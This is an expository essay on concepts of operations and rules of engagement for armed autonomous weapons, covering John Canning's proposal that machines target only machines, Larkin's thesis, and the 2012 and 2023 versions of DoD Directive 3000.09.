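# When armed robots may engage machines and when they may engage people: concepts of operations for armed autonomous systems

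## What a rule of engagement for an armed robot has to decide

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Other writers commonly use this definition. Weapons that fit it are older than the debate about them. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the deep sea floor. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine, with nobody involved after the crew had laid it and switched it on. Armed machines on land are a harder case because soldiers, civilians, weapons and vehicles share the same ground.

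A rule of engagement for an armed robot has to specify what the robot may attack. Engagement authority is the power to decide that forces may attack a particular target. A person can keep that authority or delegate it to a machine for a class of targets. In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy laboratory, proposed delegating it to machines when the targets are weapons but requiring a person to decide when the targets are people. Others would divide the authority differently or let commanders decide how to divide it.

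### Four layers of rules

Four kinds of rule bear on the matter, and arguments about armed robots often run them together.

States make the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law, or the law of war) through treaties and custom. It can forbid a weapon outright or forbid a particular attack, and no commander can waive it. It may place few limits on autonomy as such. Cherry and Johnson, officers who teach law at the US Naval War College, argue in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that even a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians could be lawful on the high seas or in an empty desert, where there are no civilians to hit. Opponents of these weapons dispute that reading of the law. If that reading is right, most of the practical limits have to come from other sources.

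Some limits come from national policy. A defence ministry writes a directive that binds only its own forces. The directive can add restrictions beyond the law, such as requiring senior officials to approve a weapon before anyone builds or fields it, but it cannot permit what the law forbids. A later minister can rewrite it. The American directive on autonomy in weapons, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

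The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for military lawyers, gives the official definition of rules of engagement as directives from competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits under which forces will start or continue combat. The US Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, much of it secret, and commanders further down add rules for a theatre or a mission. Politics shapes these rules as much as law does. They can't permit anything the law forbids, but they can be stricter than the law, since a government may put a target or a weapon off limits to avoid escalation or because of how an attack would look abroad.

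Under the American default, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved approval for itself. So if an armed robot has passed its legal and policy reviews and nobody has written a restriction on it, the commander may send it out. No rule of engagement removes a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit.

A concept of operations describes how people mean to use a system, who will use it, and how the work divides between people and machines. Usually the developers and the service that will operate the system write it together. It has no legal force of its own, but it is written early enough to shape the design, which limits what the machine can do in the field. For this reason Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide to robotics for military lawyers, suggests asking the engineers how the level of autonomy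 will change under the expected concept of operations, and how high it will go.

One layer can permit a shot that another rules out. Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun guards an airfield, and an enemy soldier sets up a mortar in a field outside. The law allows an attack on both the mortar and the soldier. A ministry's directive might bar the robot from firing at a person without an operator's approval. That month's rules of engagement might forbid any fire beyond the fence because of truce talks. The engineers, working from the concept of operations, may not have given the robot software to recognise a mortar. A claim that a robot "may not" shoot people is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which layer imposes the limit.

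### The engagement sequence, and where a person can stand in it

An engagement is a chain of actions that ends in an attack. According to Work, the military calls it the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". Lists of its steps vary in length, but this section uses six. If a missile is flying at a warship, for example, a radar first detects an object. The system then tracks it closely enough to predict where it will be, and identifies it as a missile, an airliner, a friendly aircraft or a flock of birds. A person or a program decides whether to attack. If the decision is to attack, the weapon fires. The last step is to assess whether the shot destroyed the target or another is needed.

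Machines have performed every step of an engagement for decades. Canning's *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* reports that the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, automatically does everything from search and threat evaluation through firing to kill assessment and ceasefire. The Aegis system on American warships has a mode that automates the same steps, including the decision to engage a second time.

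A person can stand in three places along this chain, and the usual names for them refer to a control loop:

- **In the loop.** The machine does part of the work, then stops and waits. A person approves the attack on that particular target before the weapon fires.
- **On the loop.** The machine carries the engagement through by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can work this way, and so can Aegis.
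- **Out of the loop.** A person activates the weapon and has no further part in what it attacks. CAPTOR is an example.

These labels are slightly misleading because they suggest that the distinction depends on whether a person stays in contact with the weapon. For Work, it depends on whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon, which makes it semi-autonomous, or the weapon selects the target after a person activates it, which makes it autonomous. The Pentagon classes a heat-seeking missile as semi-autonomous, even though no one can control it after launch, because the pilot chose the aircraft it is chasing.

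Some cases in between are harder to classify. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition finds a vehicle on its own. A person chooses the group but not the individual vehicles. The Pentagon counts this as semi-autonomous too. That classification is defensible when the group is a tank column within 1,500 by 500 feet, the optimal pattern for a single bomb. It becomes harder to defend as the area grows, and a crew can spread the munitions more widely by releasing them from higher up.

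A machine's place on the scale also isn't fixed. In 2011 the Pentagon set out four levels: human operated, human delegated, human supervised and fully autonomous. A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, recommended dropping such levels. Letendre, who reports both, points out that the level changes with the subsystem, the mission and the part of the mission. Patriot and Aegis crews, for example, can take back control quickly, which they need to do when friendly aircraft are nearby. A rule therefore has to specify the person's role at the moment of decision for a given kind of target, because classifying the whole robot as autonomous or not is too coarse.

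Even with no human in or on the loop, someone has decided beforehand that the weapon may be used in a particular place and period, instead of judging each target. CAPTOR's risk was low because no civilian objects lay in the water it covered and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. By contrast, LOCAAS, a small flying weapon meant to hunt for missile launchers, could fly out 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but Pentagon officials never fielded it because they feared that it would hit the wrong thing, and that the danger would grow with the size of the area and the length of the search.

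### Free, tight and hold

Air defence offers a working model of how commanders hand out the authority to fire. Crews have little time, they see most targets only as marks on a screen, and the sky may be full of their own side's aircraft. So a commander sets a weapon control status in advance. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, adapted the definitions for defence against small drones from a 2015 manual of the American services:

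- **Weapons hold:** crews fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- **Weapons tight:** crews fire only at drones they have recognised as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any drone they have not positively recognised as friendly.

The crew may shoot down a drone that nobody can identify under free, but not under tight. The sensors, the crew and the drone can be exactly the same in both cases. The commander changes only who bears the risk of not knowing what the drone is, and would presumably choose free when few friendly or civilian aircraft are around and a missed enemy would do great harm.

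Commanders can also set the status separately for each class of target. A battery might be at tight for aircraft and at free for drones, so its crew would need no further permission to engage a drone but much better evidence to engage an aircraft. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, so it applies whatever the status, but it may or may not extend to defending others.

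Recent American policy on drones over military bases is similar. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance that the Secretary signed on December 8, 2025, describes commanders as having discretion to defend their airspace against all kinds of drone threats. According to C-UAS Hub's *JIATF 401 Issues Updated Counter Drone Guidance for US Military Installations*, the guidance also removes an earlier restriction to the fence line and lets commanders judge hostile intent from the totality of circumstances. The guidance gives this discretion to people rather than software, but the discretion is wide and applies to a single class of object with nobody aboard.

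### Positive identification, lawful status and hostile intent

Weapons tight and weapons free both depend on recognising targets. The US military calls the recognition required before an attack "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military target.

Lawful status is a fact about the target, whereas positive identification concerns what the attacker knows. An enemy truck full of shells is a military objective, an object the law allows forces to attack because it contributes to military action and destroying it offers an advantage. The truck is a military objective even if nobody has noticed it, so a pilot who bombs it on a guess has hit a lawful target without identifying it.

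The American standing rules of engagement allow US forces to respond in self-defence to a hostile act or to hostile intent, whoever the attacker is. A hostile act is the use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people and property, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of that force. Both are judged by conduct, so a stranger speeding towards a checkpoint may give the guards grounds to shoot even if he belongs to no armed force. Once the competent authority has declared a force hostile, however, US units may attack its members without waiting for any threat. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". A sleeping soldier of a declared hostile force is therefore a lawful target, even though he shows no hostile intent.

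A ship's radar signature may show its status, but judging intent requires prompting a reaction and interpreting it. The handbook describes how soldiers at a checkpoint use signs, barriers, loudspeakers, laser dazzlers and warning shots partly to see how the driver responds. They train with role players who approach calmly, become agitated and may finally open fire. Writing the same rule for a robot means turning it into a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack, and "imminent" is hard to express as sensor readings.

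"Reasonable certainty" is no easier to specify. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* finds that the law requires a reasonable level of certainty that a target is a valid military objective, but that different sources explain the standard differently. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat it as a single threshold, "certain enough". Human attackers can work with a phrase like that, but a programmer has to choose a setting, and how often a machine would be wrong at that setting has to be measured.

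### What identification leaves open

An attack on a correctly identified target can still be unlawful. In *Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015), Schmitt and Widmar break a targeting operation into five elements: the target, the weapon, the execution of the attack, the incidental harm and the location. An attack has to satisfy the rules for every one. American practice also separates identifying the target from estimating incidental harm. According to the Department of Defense's *Damage Estimate Methodology*, positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage.

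Three principles govern the attack itself. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, given the circumstances at the time. An older rule also forbids attacking anyone who is surrendering or who is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness.

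Cherry and Johnson cite the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* for the American view that all of these duties fall on people, not on weapons. The law therefore still applies when a machine fires without human approval, and whoever activates it must be satisfied beforehand that its attacks will comply. Cherry and Johnson expect commanders to meet this requirement by limiting such weapons to simple surroundings, where there are few civilians or where precautions can deal with the risk. That works well for a minefield in deep water but much less well for a street, as they more or less concede when they call dense urban settings the difficult case.

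Judging in advance is also harder when the target is a person than when it is a machine. Distinction applies to trucks as much as to people, and a missile that destroys a truck may kill its driver. But a person, unlike a truck or a radar set, can become protected by surrendering or being wounded. That can happen in the second it takes to drop a rifle, after the commander has made every judgment. Air-defence crews already let machines fire at incoming missiles without asking. A rule of engagement has to decide whether permission to fire without asking should depend on whether the target is a machine or a person.

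## The view that machines may target machines and people must target people

Canning thinks that machines may target machines and people must target people. He was chief engineer of a division at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the US Navy researches and tests weapons. The slides in which he set out this rule are one engineer's proposal and are not binding, but they state it more plainly than most later writing on the subject.

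### One operator for every vehicle

Canning was partly trying to solve a staffing problem. The United States kept an operator in the "weapons release" loop of every armed unmanned vehicle to prevent it from killing someone by accident. Canning describes that operator as "welded" to the vehicle and calls the arrangement a "performance- and cost-killer" for a force that wants many such vehicles.

*Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 chapter by Canning and Gerhard Dabringer of the Austrian Military Chaplaincy, explains where the cost comes from. An armed drone puts an expensive machine between a soldier and his weapon. With a few drones that hardly matters, but a large force has to pay for all the machines and all the operators, and people are typically the largest cost over a system's life. Drones had also created some new work, because a camera that can watch one place for hours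 needs staff to watch the pictures. Developers therefore wanted one operator to run many machines.

Canning puts no figure on the saving. The cost argument alone also doesn't lead to his rule, since a force would save at least as many operators by letting its robots attack everything, including people. He gives another reason for restraint in the first part of the slides. He argues that destruction beyond what the military objective requires can prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to secure, and that television has made the public less willing to accept it. He illustrates this with photographs of Dresden, Hiroshima and Vietnam rather than with evidence about how wars end. Lawyers seem to have influenced the specific form of the rule more than this history did.

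### What the Navy's lawyers would accept

On September 23, 2003, the Dahlgren laboratory held a meeting about arming unmanned systems. Canning (2009), in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, an article for an engineering society's magazine, calls it "an historic meeting between lawyers and engineers". He recalls that the hosts wanted to know what it would take to build systems that could decide for themselves when to fire. They expected the law to be a major obstacle, so they invited the international law division of the Navy's Judge Advocate General, who heads its legal branch, and the general counsel's office of the Secretary of Defense.

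The Department of Defense requires a legal review of every weapon it acquires. Canning lists the three questions reviewers ask: whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it against a lawful target, and whether a treaty or American law forbids it. Reviewers apply these questions to the weapon's intended use, because a soldier can use any lawful weapon unlawfully. Canning considers the second question, discrimination, the critical one for armed autonomous systems.

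Canning and Dabringer report the condition that emerged from Canning's discussions with the Navy's lawyers. If engineers designed an armed unmanned system to target people, the lawyers would insist on a person in the loop to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and to control the weapon. If they designed it to target the "bow" or the "arrow" but not the human "archer", it could be used autonomously. The reason given in the chapter is that insurgents and civilians dress the same and look alike, soldiers already struggle to tell them apart, and a machine will not find it any easier.

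This view understandably appealed to an engineer. Reviewers judge a weapon by its intended use, so designers who declare that a robot is for attacking launchers have to show that it can tell a launcher from a bus, but not that it can tell fighters from civilians.

This is Canning's own account of what lawyers expected to require, not a written legal opinion. The condition reflects the lawyers' worry about what a machine could recognise, not a general rule about targets. The slides quote a military lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who saw no legal difference in many situations between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it.

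Canning followed the meeting with a Dahlgren report in 2005, *A Definitive Work on Factors Impacting the Arming of Unmanned Vehicles*. Despite the title, he calls the subject "largely uncharted waters" and asks readers to send him issues he has missed, according to extracts posted on the Secret Projects forum by a member, Grey Havoc. Two earlier Navy studies had touched on arming these vehicles without going into detail. Canning writes that the American public expects few casualties, which favours sending machines, but that officials feared autonomous machines would go "out of control" and kill the wrong people. The reluctance had eased somewhat after Predator drones fired missiles successfully in Afghanistan and Yemen. But operators controlled those drones remotely, so their success did nothing to solve the staffing problem.

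### The rule and its two tables

The 2006 slides state the rule in two lines: "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". Under the first, engineers would design armed systems to identify, target and neutralise or destroy the enemy's weapons, but not the people who use them. Under the second, operators would control the robot remotely whenever forces needed to target a person. Canning's example is an attack meant to disable the enemy's command structure. A "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy would switch the robot between the two modes.

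He then gives two tables. One covers what the law lets forces target, and the other covers the smaller set he would allow to autonomous systems. Side by side they come to this:

| Objects at the scene | People at the scene | What the law lets forces target | What the rule lets machines target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective | Lawful targets | Objects and people | Objects only |
| Military objective | Not lawful targets | Objects only | Objects only |
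| Not a military objective | Lawful targets | People only | Nothing |
| Not a military objective | Not lawful targets | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows both end in "nothing", but for different reasons. He writes "Can't Target" where nothing at the scene is a lawful target, which is a legal limit. He writes "Won't Target" where the only lawful targets are people, which is a choice he describes as "purposefully restricting the target set". Among the layers of rules, this restriction belongs to the concept of operations. A government could adopt it as policy or drop it without changing the law.

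The rule covers weapons, but the tables let a machine attack any object that is a military objective. A bridge can be a military objective when an enemy column is about to cross it and an ordinary bridge the next day, so recognising its shape isn't enough to establish whether it is a military objective. Canning doesn't address this difference between the rule and the tables, and his case is much stronger for weapons than for objects in general.

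The tables also cover only what a machine may aim at. In the second row, a missile battery might stand beside a block of flats. The battery is a lawful target and the residents aren't, so both tables give the battery as the target. Somebody still has to judge whether the expected harm to the residents would be excessive, and a machine that recognises batteries perfectly may be unable to do that. Under Canning's rule, the commander who sends the robot would presumably have to make that judgment in advance.

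He does not specify who turns the dial. A commander could set it before a mission, much as an air-defence commander sets one weapon control status for drones and another for aircraft. If an operator turns it during the mission, someone has to watch closely enough to notice that the target is now a person, so the robot saves less human effort. If the robot turns it, the decision that a person should take over would depend on software.

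### An uncrewed launcher and its commander

Suppose an uncrewed enemy rocket launcher stands on open ground and receives orders by radio from an officer in a tent a kilometre away. The launcher and the officer are both lawful targets, so a pilot could attack either. A commander sends an armed robot into the area in autonomous mode. The robot detects the launcher, matches it to a known type and, with nobody nearby to warn, destroys it without consulting anyone.

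The rule fits this case well because a launcher can't surrender, few civilian vehicles look like one, and waiting for an operator might give it time to fire.

If the robot's cameras also pick up the officer, it does not fire on him, because he falls into the "Won't Target" cell. If the commander decides that the officer is worth attacking, an operator takes control of the robot, finds the tent, checks that the man inside is the right one and is not wounded or surrendering, and fires. The commander may often decide against attacking, since an officer without a launcher is much less of a threat, and Canning hopes to disarm a force in this way without killing its members.

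The outcome changes if the officer moves. If he is standing beside the launcher when the robot finds it, the robot may still attack the launcher, and he may die in the blast. If he is sitting in an armoured command vehicle, the vehicle is a military objective, and under the tables the robot may attack it with him inside. A human must therefore decide whether to attack him when he is in a tent, but not when he is doing the same job in a vehicle. Under the law this is unremarkable, because he is a lawful target in both places. It is a problem for anyone who supports the rule because they think no machine should make the decision that kills a person.

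### Five weapons that already chose their targets

Canning claims that "legal precedent has been set" for his rule and lists five weapon systems to prove it. By precedent he means that the American services had already fielded these systems, not that a court had ruled on them. He describes them with an image he took from his talks with the lawyers, in which the archer is the enemy, the bow is the enemy's weapon or vehicle, and the arrow is whatever it fires. Each system, he writes, "directly targets either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer".

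The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, in service from 1983 to about 1992, targeted machines rather than people. A crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance from the ship's expected position, the missile began to fly a winding search pattern, scanning for enemy radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on to a target. The missile selected the ship it flew at, although the crew had launched it to hit a particular one. Canning quotes the Navy's legal handbook, which allows weapons that fly beyond the horizon if their sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, are good enough for "effective target discrimination".

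The Tomahawk may not have met that condition comfortably. In Defense Media Network's *Interview With Vice Adm. David A. Dunaway, USN (Ret.)*, the interviewer recalls historian Norman Friedman's account of how hard it was to be sure the missile would not hit a cruise ship instead. Dunaway agrees that the problem is hard but believes it is now technically solvable. On an earlier slide, Canning also uses a cruise ship and a warship to illustrate why discrimination is difficult.

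CAPTOR, the deep-sea mine, also targeted machines rather than the people operating them. Canning calls it a "mousetrap that chases the mouse". It is a stronger precedent than the Tomahawk because it attacked only submarines, and hardly any civilians travel by submarine.

The other three systems mostly target incoming missiles. The automatic mode of Aegis, called Auto-Special, selects threats from the air. Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun, is the last defence against anti-ship missiles that have got past a ship's other weapons, and it also selects fixed-wing aircraft. For Patriot, Canning stresses how little time the crew has, using figures from the website HowStuffWorks. The radar may lock on to a missile 50 miles away, and at Mach 5 the missile covers about a mile every second, which leaves the crew less than a minute. He doesn't mention the aircraft that Patriot and Aegis units have shot down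 by mistake.

All five systems work at sea or in the air, where there is relatively little to confuse with the target. None picks out a rifle in a street or a gun truck in a village, as a ground robot would have to. The closest the slides come to a land example is a comparison of landmines. Most of the world has given up anti-personnel mines, while anti-tank mines are less debated, although Canning traces the objection mainly to mines that stay lethal for decades.

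The list also shows that "machine" includes machines with people aboard. Warships and submarines have crews, and most of the aircraft Phalanx might fire at have pilots. Canning's rule limits only what a machine may aim at, and he accepts that people may still die "as a secondary consequence of going after the weapon of war".

### Finding weapons and warning their owners

A robot must find weapons on land before it can attack them. Canning proposes sensors across the whole spectrum, including imaging radar, infrared and low-light cameras, and doubts that any single sensor would be enough. Software would combine the readings, search the battlefield, recognise weapons and pass information about new types to other robots. In 2006 he listed these as technologies to develop, and he reports no trial in which a robot found a rifle.

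The robot would then tell the enemy that it was targeting his weapon. The devices pictured on the slides include a loudspeaker that carries a voice over long distances and Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin painfully and might drive a person away from his weapon. Once the enemy had left his weapon, the robot would destroy it with a gun, a missile or a directed-energy weapon. Canning says the enemy can choose to abandon his weapon and live, or keep using it and die.

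This is hard to reconcile with his demand for speed. He wants stabilised guns that shoot faster and straighter than a person, and he wants the robot to stay inside the enemy's "OODA loop", meaning that it acts before the enemy has had time to observe, think and respond. A warning gives the enemy that time, and a soldier who hears it can drop his rifle, but he can also fire it or run behind a wall with it. The slides don't specify how long the robot should wait, and much of the rule's potential to save lives depends on that.

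Return fire is even harder to reconcile with the rule. Canning expects the enemy to shoot at his robots, so he suggests armour, spare components and active defences. Some of these would stop the incoming round, while others would attack its source ("Kill the source", in the slide's words), on the ground that the shooter has already shown hostile intent. If the source is an artillery piece, a machine is attacking a machine, which the rule allows. But if it is a man with a rifle, the robot must either hit the rifle without targeting the man or break the rule. Self-defence is a difficult case because American rules never remove a commander's duty to defend the unit, but it's not clear that an unoccupied robot needs defending if that means killing someone.

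He also worries about spoofing, where an enemy tricks the robot into killing when it shouldn't. Political support for the robots could then vanish almost at once. His remedy is modelled on the cameras that American police cars carry to record traffic stops. The robot would record its sensor data before and during every engagement, and its operators would download the recordings. He expects these to supply "direct evidence of enemy guilt". They might, but they would be just as good at showing that the robot had made a mistake without being tricked. In either case, they would help only after the killing had happened.

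### Remote control and requests for permission

A popular version of the rule comes from a 2007 news article, The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots*, which introduced the proposal to a wider audience as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. According to the article, Canning wanted robots to ask an operator for permission before targeting humans.

In the slides, however, Canning has human operators control the robot remotely from inside the "weapons-control-loop" when people are the target. The lawyers' condition similarly requires a person to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and to control the weapon.

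In a permission system, the machine searches for people, selects one as a target and presents that person to an operator, who approves or refuses. The machine needs a target profile for human beings, and the operator starts from its suggestion. Under remote control, the operator finds and chooses the target, so the machine needs no such profile. An operator who only answers requests could in theory serve many robots, but one who drives a robot and aims its gun is again occupied with that robot alone, which is the problem Canning set out to solve.

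The saving therefore depends on how often the target is a person. Robots could operate in autonomous mode most of the time against an enemy with tanks, aircraft and missile batteries. If the enemy were insurgents with few heavy weapons, operators might be at the controls most of the time and the force would save very little.

The Register also doubted that air-defence weapons could follow the rule, since radar has trouble telling a crewed jet from an incoming missile and there may be no time to ask a person about the jet. That objection rests on the misreading, because a fighter jet is a weapon and Canning's rule lets a machine attack it without asking, even with a pilot aboard. It is still difficult to tell an enemy jet from an airliner.

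### Weapons that people carry and weapons that people ride

In their 2010 chapter, Canning and Dabringer refine the image of the bow by distinguishing weapons the enemy carries, such as a rifle or pistol, from those he rides, such as a tank or warship.

The authors point out that an attacker doesn't have to destroy a weapon that has people aboard. A "mobility kill" disables a ship's engine or steering. A "mission kill" stops the weapon from doing its job, for example by putting a hole through a tank's main gun barrel. Either could leave the crew alive, whereas sinking the ship would drown them. Because the crew remain lawful targets, the authors accept a limited number of deaths among them. They call these deaths collateral damage, though the term normally refers to harm to civilians and civilian property.

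For a weapon that someone is carrying, they suggest using something like Active Denial to separate him from it. The Register had already objected that the approach might not work so well for an AK-47. Canning's favourite illustration is a robot that walks up to an enemy soldier, takes the rifle out of his hands, cuts it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, gives him back the pieces and wishes him a nice day. He calls this robot his "dream machine", which gave his 2009 article its title. He uses the joke to make the point that a robot's weapon doesn't have to be a gun or a missile. No soldier's life depends on the robot surviving, so it can get close enough to try gentler methods. The illustration doesn't explain how the robot would take a rifle from someone who was firing it.

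Canning and Dabringer also answer a rival proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wanted to give armed machines software that would let them attack enemy fighters while obeying the laws of war. They reply that nobody could know when such complex software was free of bugs, and that Pentagon lawyers thought a machine that targeted people was unlikely to pass legal review. The legal objection fits Canning's rule, but the objection about bugs also applies to his own robots, because software that recognises weapons can have bugs, and a robot that mistakes a tripod for a machine gun may kill a surveyor.

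Canning continued to work on the subject after he left the Navy. According to NSWC Dahlgren Division's *DoD, Industry and University UxS Experts Convene at Navy Technical Exchange* (2017), he had been pursuing the autonomous use of weapons since late 2002, and his start-up was developing an autonomous vehicle to detect explosives and drugs. Such a sensor could help find some of the things his rule would let machines attack, though his stated aim was to keep people at a safe distance from explosives.

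### A naval officer's version of the rule

Larkin (2011) came to a similar conclusion in *Brave New Warfare*, his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Matthew Larkin was a Navy lieutenant, and the military ethicist George Lucas was one of his advisers. He asked which uses of autonomous armed aircraft would be permissible and whether a person had to stay in the chain of decisions leading to a killing. He found that autonomy and lethal force combine best when the targets are weapons systems and aircraft in "highly scripted environments", not enemy personnel.

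The thesis is an argument from law, ethics and past weapons, so it doesn't test whether the rule would work. It isn't wholly independent of Canning, since Larkin quotes his remark about cost. But Larkin gives more thought than Canning to where a force could use such machines. His best case is a battle over open water between two fleets, like the Battle of Midway in 1942, where almost everything in the area belongs to one side or the other. A land war between uniformed armies comes next, with a greater risk to civilians. He considers irregular warfare the hardest setting, and his example shows why even a rule about weapons may fail there. Software can recognise the shape of an AK-47, but it can't tell whether the man carrying it is a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock, whose rifle isn't a military objective.

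Larkin is stricter than Canning about supervision. He wants at least executive oversight of every armed autonomous aircraft, with an operator who can stop a strike at the last moment if, for example, the machine has mistaken a children's football field for a target. The aircraft would then be an operator-supervised system even when it was attacking weapons. Canning's tables contain no such requirement, and adding one would again reduce the number of machines each operator could handle.

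Larkin also thinks the exact rules of engagement should stay secret when commanders can switch an aircraft's autonomous mode on and off, because an enemy who knows when they may use it can exploit that knowledge. But Canning's scheme needs some publicity, because a soldier will abandon his weapon only if he believes that the robot will then leave him alone. An enemy who believes this could also send unarmed people to disable the robot by hand. A force might announce that its robots will leave soldiers alone if they abandon their weapons, but keep the setting of the dial secret. Even then, soldiers would soon learn a good deal by watching the robots.

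Canning and Larkin also have different reasons for drawing this line. The lawyers Canning consulted doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian. Larkin shares that doubt but adds a moral objection, drawing on Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. He argues that moral decisions belong to human beings and that soldiers cannot hand over their responsibility for killing to a machine. Machines that were much better at telling fighters from civilians would weaken the lawyers' reason but not Larkin's moral objection.

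## The view that commanders decide how much human judgment is enough

Canning would base the human role on the target, but the US Department of Defense decides it weapon by weapon and leaves much of the rest to the commander who uses the weapon. The department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive distinguishes people from materiel (weapons, vehicles and other equipment), but only to determine how much senior scrutiny a weapon gets, and officials may still approve a machine that selects people as targets.

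### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This core requirement barely changed between the two versions.

Most of that sentence is open to interpretation. It requires the weapon to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law and the rules of engagement. The judgment concerns "the use of force", which is broader than a single shot. A commander who picks a stretch of sea, a two-hour window and a class of warship has judged a use of force, even if he never sees the ship that the weapon hits. The glossary does not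 define "appropriate", although it defines plain words such as "operator" and "fielding".

The phrase can't mean that a person must permit each attack, because the same directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without that permission. Judgment exercised during planning can count, since the 2023 text has reviewers check that people can exercise it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The 2012 version lacked those words.

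The closest thing to a fixed condition is a limit on time and area. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. The 2012 text limited only the time. The current text limits both, but it lets the commander set the limits and gives no maximum for either.

When the new version of the directive came out, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office receives requests for senior review, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He also said the update was "not a major policy change".

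### Targets in the texts of 2012 and 2023

By default, both versions require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Both then list uses that are exempt from this review and go through ordinary procurement. The distinction between people and equipment appears in that list.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) put supervised autonomous weapons on the list for the local defence of crewed bases and platforms against very fast or very numerous attacks. These weapons could select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Under the next paragraph, every use outside the list needed approval from the three officials. The policy therefore allowed a supervised gun that selected people as targets if all three officials approved it twice. The department amended the text in 2017,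 but only to update titles and references.

In 2023 the drafters dropped the words about humans and wrote "materiel targets" instead. For people this changes almost nothing, since a supervised defensive weapon that selects them still needs senior review and can still pass it. More changed in the surrounding clauses:

| Intended use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only what an operator has selected | No senior review; on an uncrewed platform it must not pick new targets if it loses contact | No senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode |
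| Supervised defence of crewed bases and platforms against fast or massed attacks | No senior review, unless it selects humans as targets | No senior review if its targets are materiel; the weapon may stand elsewhere and work over a network |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | No senior review if its targets are materiel |
| Autonomous use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against materiel | No senior review | No senior review |
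| Other autonomous weapons, including those that select people | Senior review | Senior review |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is the largest change. Supervised weapons that protect crewed sites are exempt from senior review only if they are for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The clause on uncrewed vehicles has neither condition. Breaking Defense reported the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that this makes an armed robot dog easier to develop. The exemption also bears on the question in Canning's slides of when an unoccupied robot may shoot back. Under the exemption, the robot may fire at an attacking drone or a gun truck while an operator watches. A version designed to fire at a rifleman would need senior approval first. The text does not specify whether the rifle is a materiel target, and a designer who wanted to avoid the review might well argue that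 it is.

The 2023 version also changed the waiver, which in both versions lets the deputy secretary of defense skip the senior review when the military need is urgent. In 2012 the three reviewers could request a waiver, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023 any one of four officials can request one, and the waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to do one.

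Neither version applies to mines. CAPTOR, the torpedo-firing mine that Canning cites as a precedent, would have escaped the directive altogether.

### What the senior reviewers check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a system before formal development. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in the review before fielding.

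At the earlier gate, they mostly review plans. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and limits failures. They also verify that someone has planned realistic tests and done a preliminary legal review. Finally, they check whether the design and the concept of employment together account for risks to "non-targets". A weapon that is poor at spotting civilians might pass this check if its users intend to use it only where there are none.

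Before fielding, they require evidence that trained operators understand the controls and that the weapon has been tested against an enemy trying to defeat it. Engineers must have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unwanted ways, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in its surroundings or data. A full legal review must also be complete.

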